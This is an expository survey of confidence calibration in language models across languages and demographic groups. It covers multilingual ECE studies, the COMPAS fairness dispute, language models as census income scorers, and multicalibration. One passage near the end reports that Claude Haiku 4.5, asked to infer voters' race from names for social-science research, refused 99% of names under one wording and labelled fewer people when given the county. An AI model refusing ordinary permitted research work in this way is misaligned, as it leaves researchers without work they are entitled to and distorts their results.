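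Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration in languages where a model's accuracy is at or below chance, but their averages include those languages. Mistral scored below 25% in seven of its 14 languages other than English. Without those seven, its average ECE outside English falls from 34.2% to 25.8%, which is 1.8 points above its ECE in English. For DeepSeek, leaving out four such languages reduces the gap with English from 17.1 points to 10.2.

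Format may also explain some of LLaMA3's underconfidence. The paper describes confidence as the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1, so it should never be below 25%. But LLaMA3's average confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese, so some probability must have gone to tokens other than the four letters. In Japanese, where LLaMA3 was right 43.0% of the time, it appears underconfident by 19 points, more than in any other language. Part of this gap could be uncertainty about how to write the answer rather than which answer is right.

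Two other ways of measuring LLaMA3's confidence gave smaller gaps between English and other languages. When Zhou and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full text of each option, ECE was 20.1% in English and 27.0% in the other languages. When they let the model write its answer and then extracted the letter, ECE was 6.7% in English and 12.2% in the other languages. These tests used only 200 questions per language, and LLaMA3 was much less accurate on them even in English, so they do not reliably measure the gap either.

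### Confidence that falls too slowly

Format failure cannot affect a model that must assign a probability to every listed option. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 such models, with 26 to 57 billion parameters, in 14 languages, comparing each language with English on the same questions. In English, the models were overconfident by only 0.4 points on average. The table gives the change from English for some of the languages, averaged over the models. Growth in overconfidence is the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy; small discrepancies are due to rounding.

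| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Growth in overconfidence | Accuracy above English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | +2.7 points | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | +3.5 points | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 points | −2.4 points | +2.7 points | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 points | −1.8 points | +2.3 points | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 points | −1.0 points | +1.2 points | 93.1% |
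| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | +0.8 points | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 points | −1.3 points | +0.3 points | 93.8% |
| All 13 | −3.5 points | −1.8 points | +1.6 points | 92.6% |

Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. The resulting increase in overconfidence is far smaller than the ECE gaps for LLaMA3 or DeepSeek, but it appeared in 301 of the 325 model-language combinations. It also varied by task. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points. When models judged whether text was harmful, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3, and in Swahili overconfidence on this task grew by 11.6 points.

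The last column shows the practical effect. Du and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the accepted answers in English were correct. At the same threshold, 10% of the accepted answers in Tamil were wrong, compared with 5% in English. Reaching 95% accuracy in Tamil required a stricter threshold, which reduced the share of answers accepted to 60%, compared with 85% in English.

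Accuracy loss depended heavily on which pre-trained model developers started from. Eight models based on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6. The Qwen base model had this weakness before any fine-tuning for these tasks.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can raise a model's confidence in languages that the training data does not cover. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three pre-trained models on instruction data in high-resource languages. They compared the probabilities of the listed answers only, so answer format was not a problem here either. On a version of MMLU in 42 languages, training on one of these datasets raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma2-2B from 32.6% to 37.2%, but also raised its ECE from 5.1% to 31.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy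 rose from 43.1% to 43.9% and ECE from 2.3% to 7.1%. In Yoruba, which was not in the training data, confidence rose with no change in accuracy.

Huang and colleagues largely prevented this with label smoothing. In ordinary training, the target probability for the correct next token is 100%. Label smoothing spreads a small part of that probability, here a tenth, evenly over all tokens. Gemma2-2B then reached almost the same accuracy (37.0%) with an ECE of 4.4%, and the method required no examples in low-resource languages. However, instruction training does not always harm calibration. On a harder test in 29 languages, it lowered Mistral-7B's ECE from 15.0% to 13.2%.

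### Errors and accidents of translation

A translation can change a question so that the answer key no longer fits. A model that answers the translated question correctly will then be marked wrong and look overconfident. Du and colleagues removed 237 MMLU questions that did not match across languages, and two known translation errors from another test, but such checks cannot find every mistake.

They also measured how much the method of translation affects accuracy by giving all 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. Accuracy was higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and significantly higher in 12. On Belebele, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% on the language model's translation and 94.1% on the human one. In Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points lower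 than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the language model's.

Overconfidence was also lower on the model's translations. Du and colleagues suggest that these stay closer to the English wording and are therefore easier for language models. If so, machine-translated tests will underestimate the problems of people who write naturally in their own language. But mistakes in the human translations could produce the same result, in which case tests that use those translations will overestimate the problems. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

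### Confidence from earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the gap they had measured. A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally produces its output from the last one. They applied the same output step to every earlier layer and recorded the probability it gave to the final layer's answer. Because the answer was the same at every layer, accuracy stayed constant and only the confidence changed.

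In English, LLaMA3's ECE fell from layer to layer and was lowest at the final layer. In most other languages, it was lowest at layer 24 of 32 or later, then rose before the final layer. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in all the model families they tested and in a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters. They think the middle layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, while training on mostly English text adapts the final layer to English.

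The final layers may also have moved probability from the option letters to other tokens, which would lower confidence in the answer because of the format. But the pattern also appeared in mathematics problems with written solutions, which don't use option letters. Some of the improvement there came simply from confidence happening to match accuracy. LLaMA3 got only 18% of the Bengali problems right, so any layer that gave about 18% confidence would have a low ECE, even if its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

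Zhou and colleagues used the finding in a method they call LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble):

1. For each language, calculate ECE at every layer on labelled questions.
2. Keep the layers with a lower ECE than the final layer.
3. Average the probabilities that these layers give to the final answer.
4. Optionally, recalibrate the average separately in each language.

The table compares LACE with simpler methods on MMMLU. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence score using the best-fitting curve that never decreases.

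| Method | LLaMA3, ECE | LLaMA3, Brier | Aya, ECE | Aya, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4% | 23.0% | 24.4% | 30.5% |
| Final layer, one temperature | 23.4% | 22.6% | 15.4% | 23.8% |
| Final layer, one isotonic curve | 20.2% | 22.6% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| One earlier layer for all languages | 14.3% | 22.8% | 17.6% | 27.1% |
| LACE | 6.0% | 20.5% | 11.4% | 22.7% |
| LACE, a temperature per language | 4.3% | 19.7% | 4.9% | 21.9% |
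| LACE, an isotonic curve per language | 3.1% | 20.5% | 3.5% | 21.5% |

The Brier score, which does not depend on how the bins are weighted, improved less than ECE. For LLaMA3, LACE also raised AUROC from 64% to 73%, so earlier layers seem to contain information about which answers are right. For Aya, AUROC hardly changed, and LACE alone had a slightly worse Brier score than a single isotonic curve for all languages. Aya was overconfident in every language, so a common correction removed much of its error.

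LACE also had an advantage over the simpler methods because it used labelled data from each language separately. The comparison does not include a separate correction for each language on the final layer, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the earlier layers. Du and colleagues tried such a correction on their models, using 500 labelled questions per language, and separate temperatures lowered average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature made the models underconfident by 2.1 points. Separate corrections treat each language as a group, as multicalibration does.

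The need for labelled questions is a serious limitation, since they are scarcest in the languages that most need the correction. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 per language. With 500, LACE selected nearly the same layers (average overlap 0.88, where 1 means identical sets), but with 100 the overlap fell to 0.51. Mistakes in recognising the language mattered less. Giving 20% of the questions a wrong language label raised LLaMA3's ECE only from 6.0% to 6.3%.

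They also trained a selector that chooses a layer from the pattern of confidence across layers, without using the language as an input. On the mathematics problems, it cut average ECE outside English from 38% to 19%, about as well as LACE did. In English, however, both methods made calibration worse, raising ECE from 15% with the final layer to 18% with LACE and 20% with the selector.

### Confidence in words

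Confidence that a model states as a number is also less reliable outside English. Zhou and colleagues asked LLaMA3 to rate its confidence from 1 to 9 on open-ended trivia and mathematics questions. ECE was 27% in English and 41% in the other languages on trivia, and 13% and 24% on mathematics. Japanese had the highest error on trivia, at 56%, with 18% of the answers correct. Most of that error must be overconfidence, because such low accuracy leaves little room for underconfidence. LLaMA3 can therefore look underconfident in Japanese on multiple-choice questions but overconfident when it writes an answer and rates its confidence.

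Models more often express confidence in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "I am certain", and languages differ in how people use them. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had models answer about 7,500 MMLU questions in five languages and include such a phrase each time. Native speakers rated the phrases as weak, moderate or strong. GPT-4o used strong phrases for 42% of its answers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak. The differences match what linguists have found in human speech.

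GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Part of the difference comes from GPT-4o's lower accuracy on these questions in Mandarin (76%, compared with 81% in English). The Mandarin questions were also machine translations, so translation errors may have contributed. Strong wording also accompanied four in five answers, so it could do little to distinguish the reliable ones.

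Models hedge more in Japanese, but readers adjust to this. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual speakers the beginning of a model's reply to a hard geography question and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation, which cancelled out the protective benefit of the extra hedging.

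### Routing questions by confidence

A fixed threshold puts Tamil speakers at a disadvantage, but English speakers can lose out when languages share a limited budget. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied cascades in which a small model passes its least confident answers to a larger one. They tested three pairs of models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on three tasks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They measured confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely options. The scoring allowed only valid option letters, so formatting failures could not affect the results.

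Hossen and colleagues pooled the four languages and passed on the half of the questions with the lowest confidence.

| Language | Share passed to larger model | Accuracy, pooled ranking | Accuracy, equal share for each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |

The small models tended to be more confident in English, so fewer English questions reached the larger model, and accuracy in English was 1.35 points lower than with equal shares from each language. Accuracy was still highest in English by a wide margin. The pattern varied by model and task. The larger model received the smallest share of questions in English in five of the nine combinations of model and task, in Bangla in three and in Urdu in one. In the most unequal case, the shares for two languages differed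 by 30 points.

Giving every language the same share had little effect on overall accuracy, which was statistically indistinguishable from that of the pooled ranking in seven of the nine combinations, slightly lower in one and slightly higher in the other. Equal shares also did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap between languages. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, confidence barely predicted which mistakes the larger model would correct (an AUROC of 51%), and for two of the three pairs of models, choosing questions by confidence did no better than choosing them at random.

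### Regional Arabic

Belebele includes standard Arabic and five regional varieties, which allows a small test of calibration across dialects. The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results for LLaMA3.

| Variety | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5% | 11.8% | 74.2% | 15.5% |
| Egyptian | 69.8% | 12.2% | 77.8% | 18.2% |
| North Levantine | 65.0% | 9.7% | 78.3% | 18.4% |
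| Najdi (central Saudi Arabia) | 62.0% | 9.6% | 78.5% | 18.8% |
| Moroccan | 58.5% | 7.7% | 72.0% | 21.2% |
| Mesopotamian (mainly Iraq) | 58.2% | 7.1% | 78.4% | 19.2% |

Accuracy was 10 to 21 points lower in the regional dialects than in standard Arabic, but ECE was about the same or lower. The differences in ECE are small for samples of 400 questions, where chance can produce an ECE of up to about five points. Even a real difference would not show that LLaMA3's confidence is more reliable in dialect. On Belebele as a whole, its average confidence was about 10 points below its accuracy. If it is also underconfident in standard Arabic, lower accuracy in a dialect brings accuracy closer to confidence and reduces ECE, even if confidence hardly changes. In that case, a confidence threshold chosen for standard Arabic would accept more wrong answers to questions from Moroccan or Iraqi users.

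This evidence is thin because it comes from one model on one reading test, Belebele. The test includes only one variety of English, so it cannot show whether speakers of African American English or Indian English face the same problem.

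## Calibration across demographic groups in predictions about people

Courts, lenders and hospitals use statistical scores to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime, repay a loan or fall ill. A score is calibrated within demographic groups if it matches the actual rate of the outcome in each group, so that among people who score 30%, 30% of the men and 30% of the women turn out to have the outcome. Fairness researchers have proved that when the outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect score with this property must make other kinds of errors at unequal rates across groups. When researchers tested language models as scorers in 2024, most of the models' scores were badly calibrated even for the population as a whole.

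A risk score is the probability of a particular outcome, not the probability that the model's prediction is correct, so a model that gives someone a 20% chance of earning over $50,000 is 80% confident that the person does not.

### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers in educational testing proposed calibration by group in the 1960s, when they asked whether the same test score predicted the same college grades for Black and white students. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes calibration by group as a widely accepted standard in that field, where a test that meets it counts as free from predictive bias. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason for it. If a score of 60% means a 60% risk in one group and a 40% risk in another, a judge who knows this has an incentive to treat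 two people with the same score differently because of their group.

The idea drew wide attention in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. In the table, "higher risk" means a score above 4. The precision figures can be calculated from the other three rows.

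| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, looked at the last row. In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, it "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias because a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. The criminologists Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel reanalysed the same data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the research institute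 where Bechtel worked. They tested calibration and found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

ProPublica replied that the tool might look unbiased to the judges who use it but looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the base rate, the precision and the two error rates are tied together. Let p be the base rate. Among N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags p(1 − miss rate)N of them. If precision is 70%, every 70 correct flags come with 30 wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

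$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate}).$$

Suppose a tool has a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
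| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

People in Group A who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the other group, although the tool is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders. Removing this difference would require changing something else. For example, lowering Group A's false positive rate to 13% at the same precision would raise its miss rate from 30% to 70%. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a tool with perfect precision, which never flags anyone wrongly.

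On the COMPAS data, the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white ones. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the false positive rate would therefore have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. It was 1.9 times as high because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white ones. Its slightly better precision for Black defendants only partly offset this. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at that cutoff too.

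A score that is calibrated in both groups can still fail Northpointe's test of equal precision at a particular cutoff. Suppose that everyone a tool flags has a score of either 60% or 90%, and that both scores are accurate in both groups. If the flagged people in one group are split evenly between the two scores, precision in that group is 75%. If nine tenths of the flagged people in the other group have the lower score, precision there is 63%.

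Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibration itself, without any cutoff. They asked whether a score could be calibrated within each group and also give the same average score to reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score to non-reoffenders in both groups. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of non-reoffenders. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

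$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

If a risk score is calibrated in two groups with different base rates of reoffending, and reoffenders have the same average score in both, non-reoffenders can also have the same average score in both only if prediction is perfect, with every reoffender scoring 100% and every non-reoffender 0%. For example, if reoffenders average 70% in both groups and the base rates are 50% and 30%, non-reoffenders average 30% in the first group and 13% in the second. The three conditions, which are calibration, equal average scores for reoffenders and equal average scores for non-reoffenders, can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires coming close to one of these two cases. The result applies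 to human judges as much as to algorithms.

Neither proof establishes which condition matters most, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation. They consider calibration within groups crucial for a risk tool, but add that it may still be important to know when the other conditions fail. Chouldechova concluded that the unequal error rates followed directly from equal precision and unequal base rates, but she didn't think this cleared the tool. If judges give longer sentences to everyone the tool flags, the average extra sentence for people who would not have reoffended is proportional to the false positive rate. With COMPAS's rates and a penalty of 12 extra months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts.

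The base rates are also open to question. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its dataset had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and miss rates, but it made precision look better than it was. Even a corrected dataset would record arrests rather than crimes, so if the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same behaviour, a score that is perfectly calibrated for arrests will overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

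### Census records as questions

A user can get a risk score from a language model by describing a person and asking, without training the model for the task. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to test how well calibrated such scores are. Their main task was to predict whether a working person earned more than $50,000 a year, as 37% of the sample did. For each of 160,000 people, software turned ten entries in the survey record into short sentences giving the person's age, sex, race, education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, marital status, place of birth and position in the household.

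Two people with identical descriptions can have different incomes, so even a perfect forecaster would often have to give a middling probability. On tests such as MMLU, by contrast, a model with enough knowledge of the subject can be right every time and should assign its answers probabilities near 1.

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models with 2 to 141 billion parameters. Sixteen formed eight pairs of a pre-trained base model and its instruction-tuned version. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which had no available base version. In the multiple-choice version of the test, the model chose between "below $50,000" and "above $50,000", and its score came from the probabilities of the two option letters, averaged over both orders of the options. In the numeric version, the model's answer was itself a probability. ECE here compares each bin's average score with its share of high earners.

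| Model | ECE, base, multiple choice | ECE, instruction-tuned, multiple choice | ECE, instruction-tuned, numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
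| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.24 | 0.05 |

For comparison, a simple logistic regression that Cruz and colleagues trained on 1.5 million other census records had an ECE of 0.03, and XGBoost, a stronger conventional method, had an ECE below 0.01. Yet the language models ranked people well. In most cases, a random high earner had about an 85% chance of receiving a higher score than a random low earner, compared with 79% for the regression and 90% for XGBoost.

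With multiple-choice questions, eight of the 17 models had a worse Brier score than a forecaster who ignores the person's details and gives everyone a 37% chance. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23.

Cruz and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning generally worsens the calibration of multiple-choice answers. Six of the eight pairs support this, but most of the average difference comes from the two Gemma models, which were almost certain that everyone earned more than $50,000. A model completely certain of this would have an ECE of 0.63. Without the Gemma models, average ECE rises only from 0.21 to 0.23. The type of error changed more consistently. Base models gave scores close to 50% and were generally underconfident, while instruction-tuned models gave scores near 0% or 100% and were overconfident. Llama 3 70B went from 7 points of underconfidence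 to 22 points of overconfidence.

Asking for a number reduced ECE for every instruction-tuned model except Yi 34B. GPT-4o mini had the lowest ECE of any language model, at 0.05, but on other questions about the same population its ECE was 0.23 for whether someone had a job and 0.22 for whether someone had moved house in the past year.

### Scores by race

Cruz and colleagues then drew separate calibration curves for white, Black and Asian people, the three largest racial groups in the survey. The curves were furthest apart for the instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B. Among people with the same actual rate of high income, Mixtral's scores were on average 0.17 lower for Black people than for Asian people, and Yi's were 0.13 lower. If Mixtral gave an Asian loan applicant a score of 0.60, a Black applicant with the same real chance of a high income would typically get about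 0.43 and fall below a cutoff of 0.50.

Sampling error can't explain gaps of this size. Even a group that made up 5% of the sample would contain 8,000 people, and chance would produce an ECE of about 0.01 in a group that large.

The gaps in the other models were less striking. Most of the other instruction-tuned models also gave Black people scores that were too low compared with other groups' scores, but by less. To compare the groups, Cruz and colleagues subtracted each group's actual rate of high income from its average score. The result was higher for Black people than for white and Asian people in every base model, and lower in every instruction-tuned model except the two Gemma models.

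Part of this split can arise even if a model's scores don't depend on race. Suppose 30% of one group and 50% of another have high incomes. A model that moves every true probability halfway toward 50% gives the first group an average score of 40%, which is 10 points too high, and the second group the correct average of 50%. A model that increases every probability's distance from 50% by half gives the first group an average of 20%, which is 10 points too low. In both cases, people with the same true chance get the same score, whatever their group. The arithmetic is the same as in the hard-easy effect, with groups in place of difficulty levels. Cruz and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, since base models keep scores near the middle and instruction-tuned models push them to the extremes.

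Neither this nor random error in the scores explains the gaps in Mixtral and Yi, which appeared between people with the same actual rate. Random error would make Black people's scores too high, because when a score is noisy, people from a group with a lower base rate usually have a lower actual rate than others with the same score. These two models must have relied too heavily on some feature that differs between the groups, though it may not have been race itself. Cruz and colleagues shuffled each feature between people to see how much worse the models ranked them, and race mattered least of the ten on average. Occupation or place of birth could have had the same effect.

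Developers have since released newer models than the 17 in the experiment, so its figures for individual models are now mainly of historical interest. Cruz and colleagues checked racial groups only on the income question and warn that the results depend heavily on the task and the model. The results don't directly cover medical risk, for example, where a score that is too low could deny a patient treatment. The direction of harm also depends on the use, since a score that is too low hurts a loan applicant but helps a defendant whose risk of reoffending is being assessed. The software is public, so an organisation that plans to use a model's scores could run the same test on its own model and groups.

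### People who ask and people described

A demographic group can be relevant to calibration in several ways, and good results in one do not imply good results in another. COMPAS and the census experiment concern the people whose outcomes a score predicts, while the comparisons between languages concerned the people who ask the questions. When a nurse writes in Tamil about a patient from Norway, the model may be less reliable because of the nurse's language or because of something about the patient. A question may also mention a group without requiring a prediction about anyone, as when a medical exam describes a 60-year-old woman and asks for the standard treatment. The correct answer is then the one in the answer key, and the group is part of the question's content, like a school subject.

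Biographies belong to this last category. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two small models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people who had come up in connection with real Google searches. A language model split the biographies into separate claims and judged whether each was true. Liu and Wu formed 77 overlapping groups from attributes of the person described, such as sex, region of origin and the number of facts recorded in Wikidata, a public database.

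One of their confidence scores was the share of repeated biographies in which the model made the same claim. They recalibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled examples, and measured calibration error as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives the square root of this error for Llama 2, which puts the figures in percentage points.

| People described | Calibration error |
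|---|---|
| All | 1.5 points |
| Few Wikidata facts, from Europe or the Middle East | 24.1 points |
| Few Wikidata facts, listed in the film database IMDb | 19.4 points |
| Few Wikidata facts, women | 15.6 points |
| Few Wikidata facts, professional athletes | 5.3 points |
| Women from the Asia-Pacific region | 4.0 points |
| Women not listed in IMDb | 3.3 points |

In percentage points, the worst group's error is about 16 times the overall error. Liu and Wu give the figure as 263 times because they compare squared errors. The difference is unlikely to be noise. When they used a form of multicalibration that took group membership into account, the worst error in any group fell to 8 points, and the overall error fell slightly too.

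The large errors were all in groups of obscure people. The error was small in both groups of women defined without the condition on Wikidata facts, so being a woman did not by itself lead to large errors. Liu and Wu suggest that the models had seen less about obscure people in training. Overconfidence would fit this explanation, but the squared errors do not show whether confidence was too high or too low.

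Part of the error could come from how the judge decided which claims were true. Methods of this kind usually check claims against Wikipedia. If an obscure person has a short article, the judge may find no support there for a true claim and count it as false, which would make the model look overconfident about obscure people.

Liu and Wu found a similar but smaller problem with conformal prediction, which offers another type of guarantee. It removes doubtful claims from a biography until everything left is correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method met its targets almost exactly for all biographies taken together, but in some settings it missed them by around 10 percentage points in the average group.

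### Race inferred from names

Social scientists who lack data on race infer it from people's names. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared three language models with traditional tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race is in the voter file. The language models gave a label or "Unknown", without a probability, so the comparison does not measure their calibration. But answering "Unknown" works like applying a confidence threshold, and its effects differed greatly between groups.

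Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters who reported being white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and 89% of its labels were correct. It left 75% of Black voters and 68% of white voters without a label, compared with 29% of Asian and 18% of Hispanic voters. A traditional tool, pyethnicity, was right 94% of the time when it labelled only the half of voters it was most confident about.

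Among the voters Haiku did label, it was right for about 67% of Black voters and 94% of Hispanic voters. Race is the answer the model has to find, so grouping voters by race groups them by correct answer, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier would look worse in some of those groups. The gap is therefore not evidence that Haiku is overconfident about Black voters. Someone who uses the labels sees only that Haiku has called a voter Black, and that label was right about 95% of the time in the sample, as calculated from the reported accuracy and a combined measure of precision and recall. As with COMPAS, precision and miss rates give different impressions of the same predictions.

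An answer of "Unknown" or a refusal isn't a reliable sign of doubt either. When Pipal and colleagues added the voter's county, Haiku labelled fewer people, even though the county makes race easier to infer, and one wording of the request made it refuse 99% of the names. They suspect that it refuses more often when a request seems to concern an identifiable person. The missing labels also distorted later results. Older Black voters were especially likely to get "Unknown", and estimates from Haiku's labels overstated the 4.3-year age difference between white and Black voters by six years.

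The traditional tools do give probabilities, and the experiment shows how calibration can fail in a group that a tool has no information about. Averaging pyethnicity's probabilities gave the share of Black voters in the sample to within 0.3 points. But 73% of Black voters and 20% of white voters were registered Democrats, and when Pipal and colleagues used the same probabilities as weights to estimate this gap, they found less than half of it.

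To see why, take 100 voters whose names each suggest an equal chance of being Black or white, and suppose that 50 are in fact Black and 50 are white. About 37 of the Black voters and 10 of the white voters will be Democrats, so 78% of the Democrats are Black, compared with 25% of the other voters. The 50% estimate of being Black is right for the whole group but 28 points too low for Democrats and 25 points too high for everyone else. The weighted estimate would be correct if the average probability for each race matched that race's true share among Democrats and among other voters. This condition is multiaccuracy with party as the group. BIRDiE, a statistical method that uses party registration to adjust each person's probabilities, came within 1 to 3 points of the true 53-point gap.

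### The redlining objection

Critics of calibration as a standard of fairness point out that a lender can meet it and still treat people badly. The usual example is redlining, the American practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often those where many Black people lived. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood. In North, 90% of borrowers repay, and in South, 60% do. Within each neighbourhood, Black and white residents repay at the same rate. Of 1,000 white applicants, 800 live in North, and of 1,000 Black applicants, 800 live in South. The bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 80%.

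The scores are perfectly calibrated for both races, because 90% of those who score 90% repay and 60% of those who score 60% repay, whether they are Black or white. But the bank rejects everyone in South, including 480 of the 660 Black applicants who would have repaid (73%) and 120 of the 840 white applicants who would have (14%).

Now suppose the bank could have looked at payment histories. In South, half of the applicants of each race have good histories and repay 95% of the time, while the other half repay 25% of the time. Scores that use this information are also calibrated for both races.

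| | Neighbourhood only | With payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated within each race | Yes | Yes |
| Loans to 1,000 white applicants | 800 | 900 |
| Loans to 1,000 Black applicants | 200 | 600 |
| White applicants rejected who would have repaid | 120 of 840 | 25 of 840 |
| Black applicants rejected who would have repaid | 480 of 660 | 100 of 660 |
| Brier score in South | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Both systems pass a test of calibration by race, so a bank that wanted to exclude Black applicants could deliberately ignore payment histories and still pass. The two systems do have different Brier scores.

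Defenders of calibration can reply that the example shows the need to check more groups. Residents of South with good payment histories are a recognisable group, and the bank scores them at 60% when 95% of them repay. Requiring calibration within that group would expose the fault. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave the same answer to their own lending example when they proposed multicalibration. The reply works only if someone has recorded the payment histories and thought to include them.

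Calibration is still worth requiring, though not sufficient. A score that is miscalibrated within a racial group gives some people worse chances than their records justify, as Mixtral's income scores did. But as Cruz and colleagues put it, a model's being calibrated "says little about the potential impact" of using it to score people. In the example, the bank with full information still lends to 90% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, because more of the Black applicants live in South. If past discrimination by lenders is one reason fewer people there can repay, a calibrated score will accurately reflect the lower repayment rate, and the bank will go on rejecting applicants from South.

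## Multicalibration: the 2018 proposal and its algorithm

A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues posted the idea in 2017 and presented it at a machine learning conference in 2018, with an algorithm that can correct any existing model. The algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level where the scores are wrong on average, corrects those scores, and repeats until it finds no more errors. In later experiments, the algorithm helped badly calibrated models and some large image and language models, but often did not help models that were already well calibrated overall.

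### Overlapping groups

A separate correction for each group is enough when groups don't overlap, but overlapping groups can require conflicting corrections. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to its answer to a long mathematics question, and its answers at that confidence are right 50% of the time in mathematics and 60% of the time on long questions. Its accuracy on long mathematics questions may differ from both figures.

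Splitting the data by every combination of attributes would remove the overlap, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Twenty such attributes give more than a million combinations, most with few or no labelled examples.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use large groups that can overlap. They include every group that a simple computation can identify from the input, such as a group defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions). With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 ways to fix the values of four, but the average group defined this way still contains one sixteenth of all cases.

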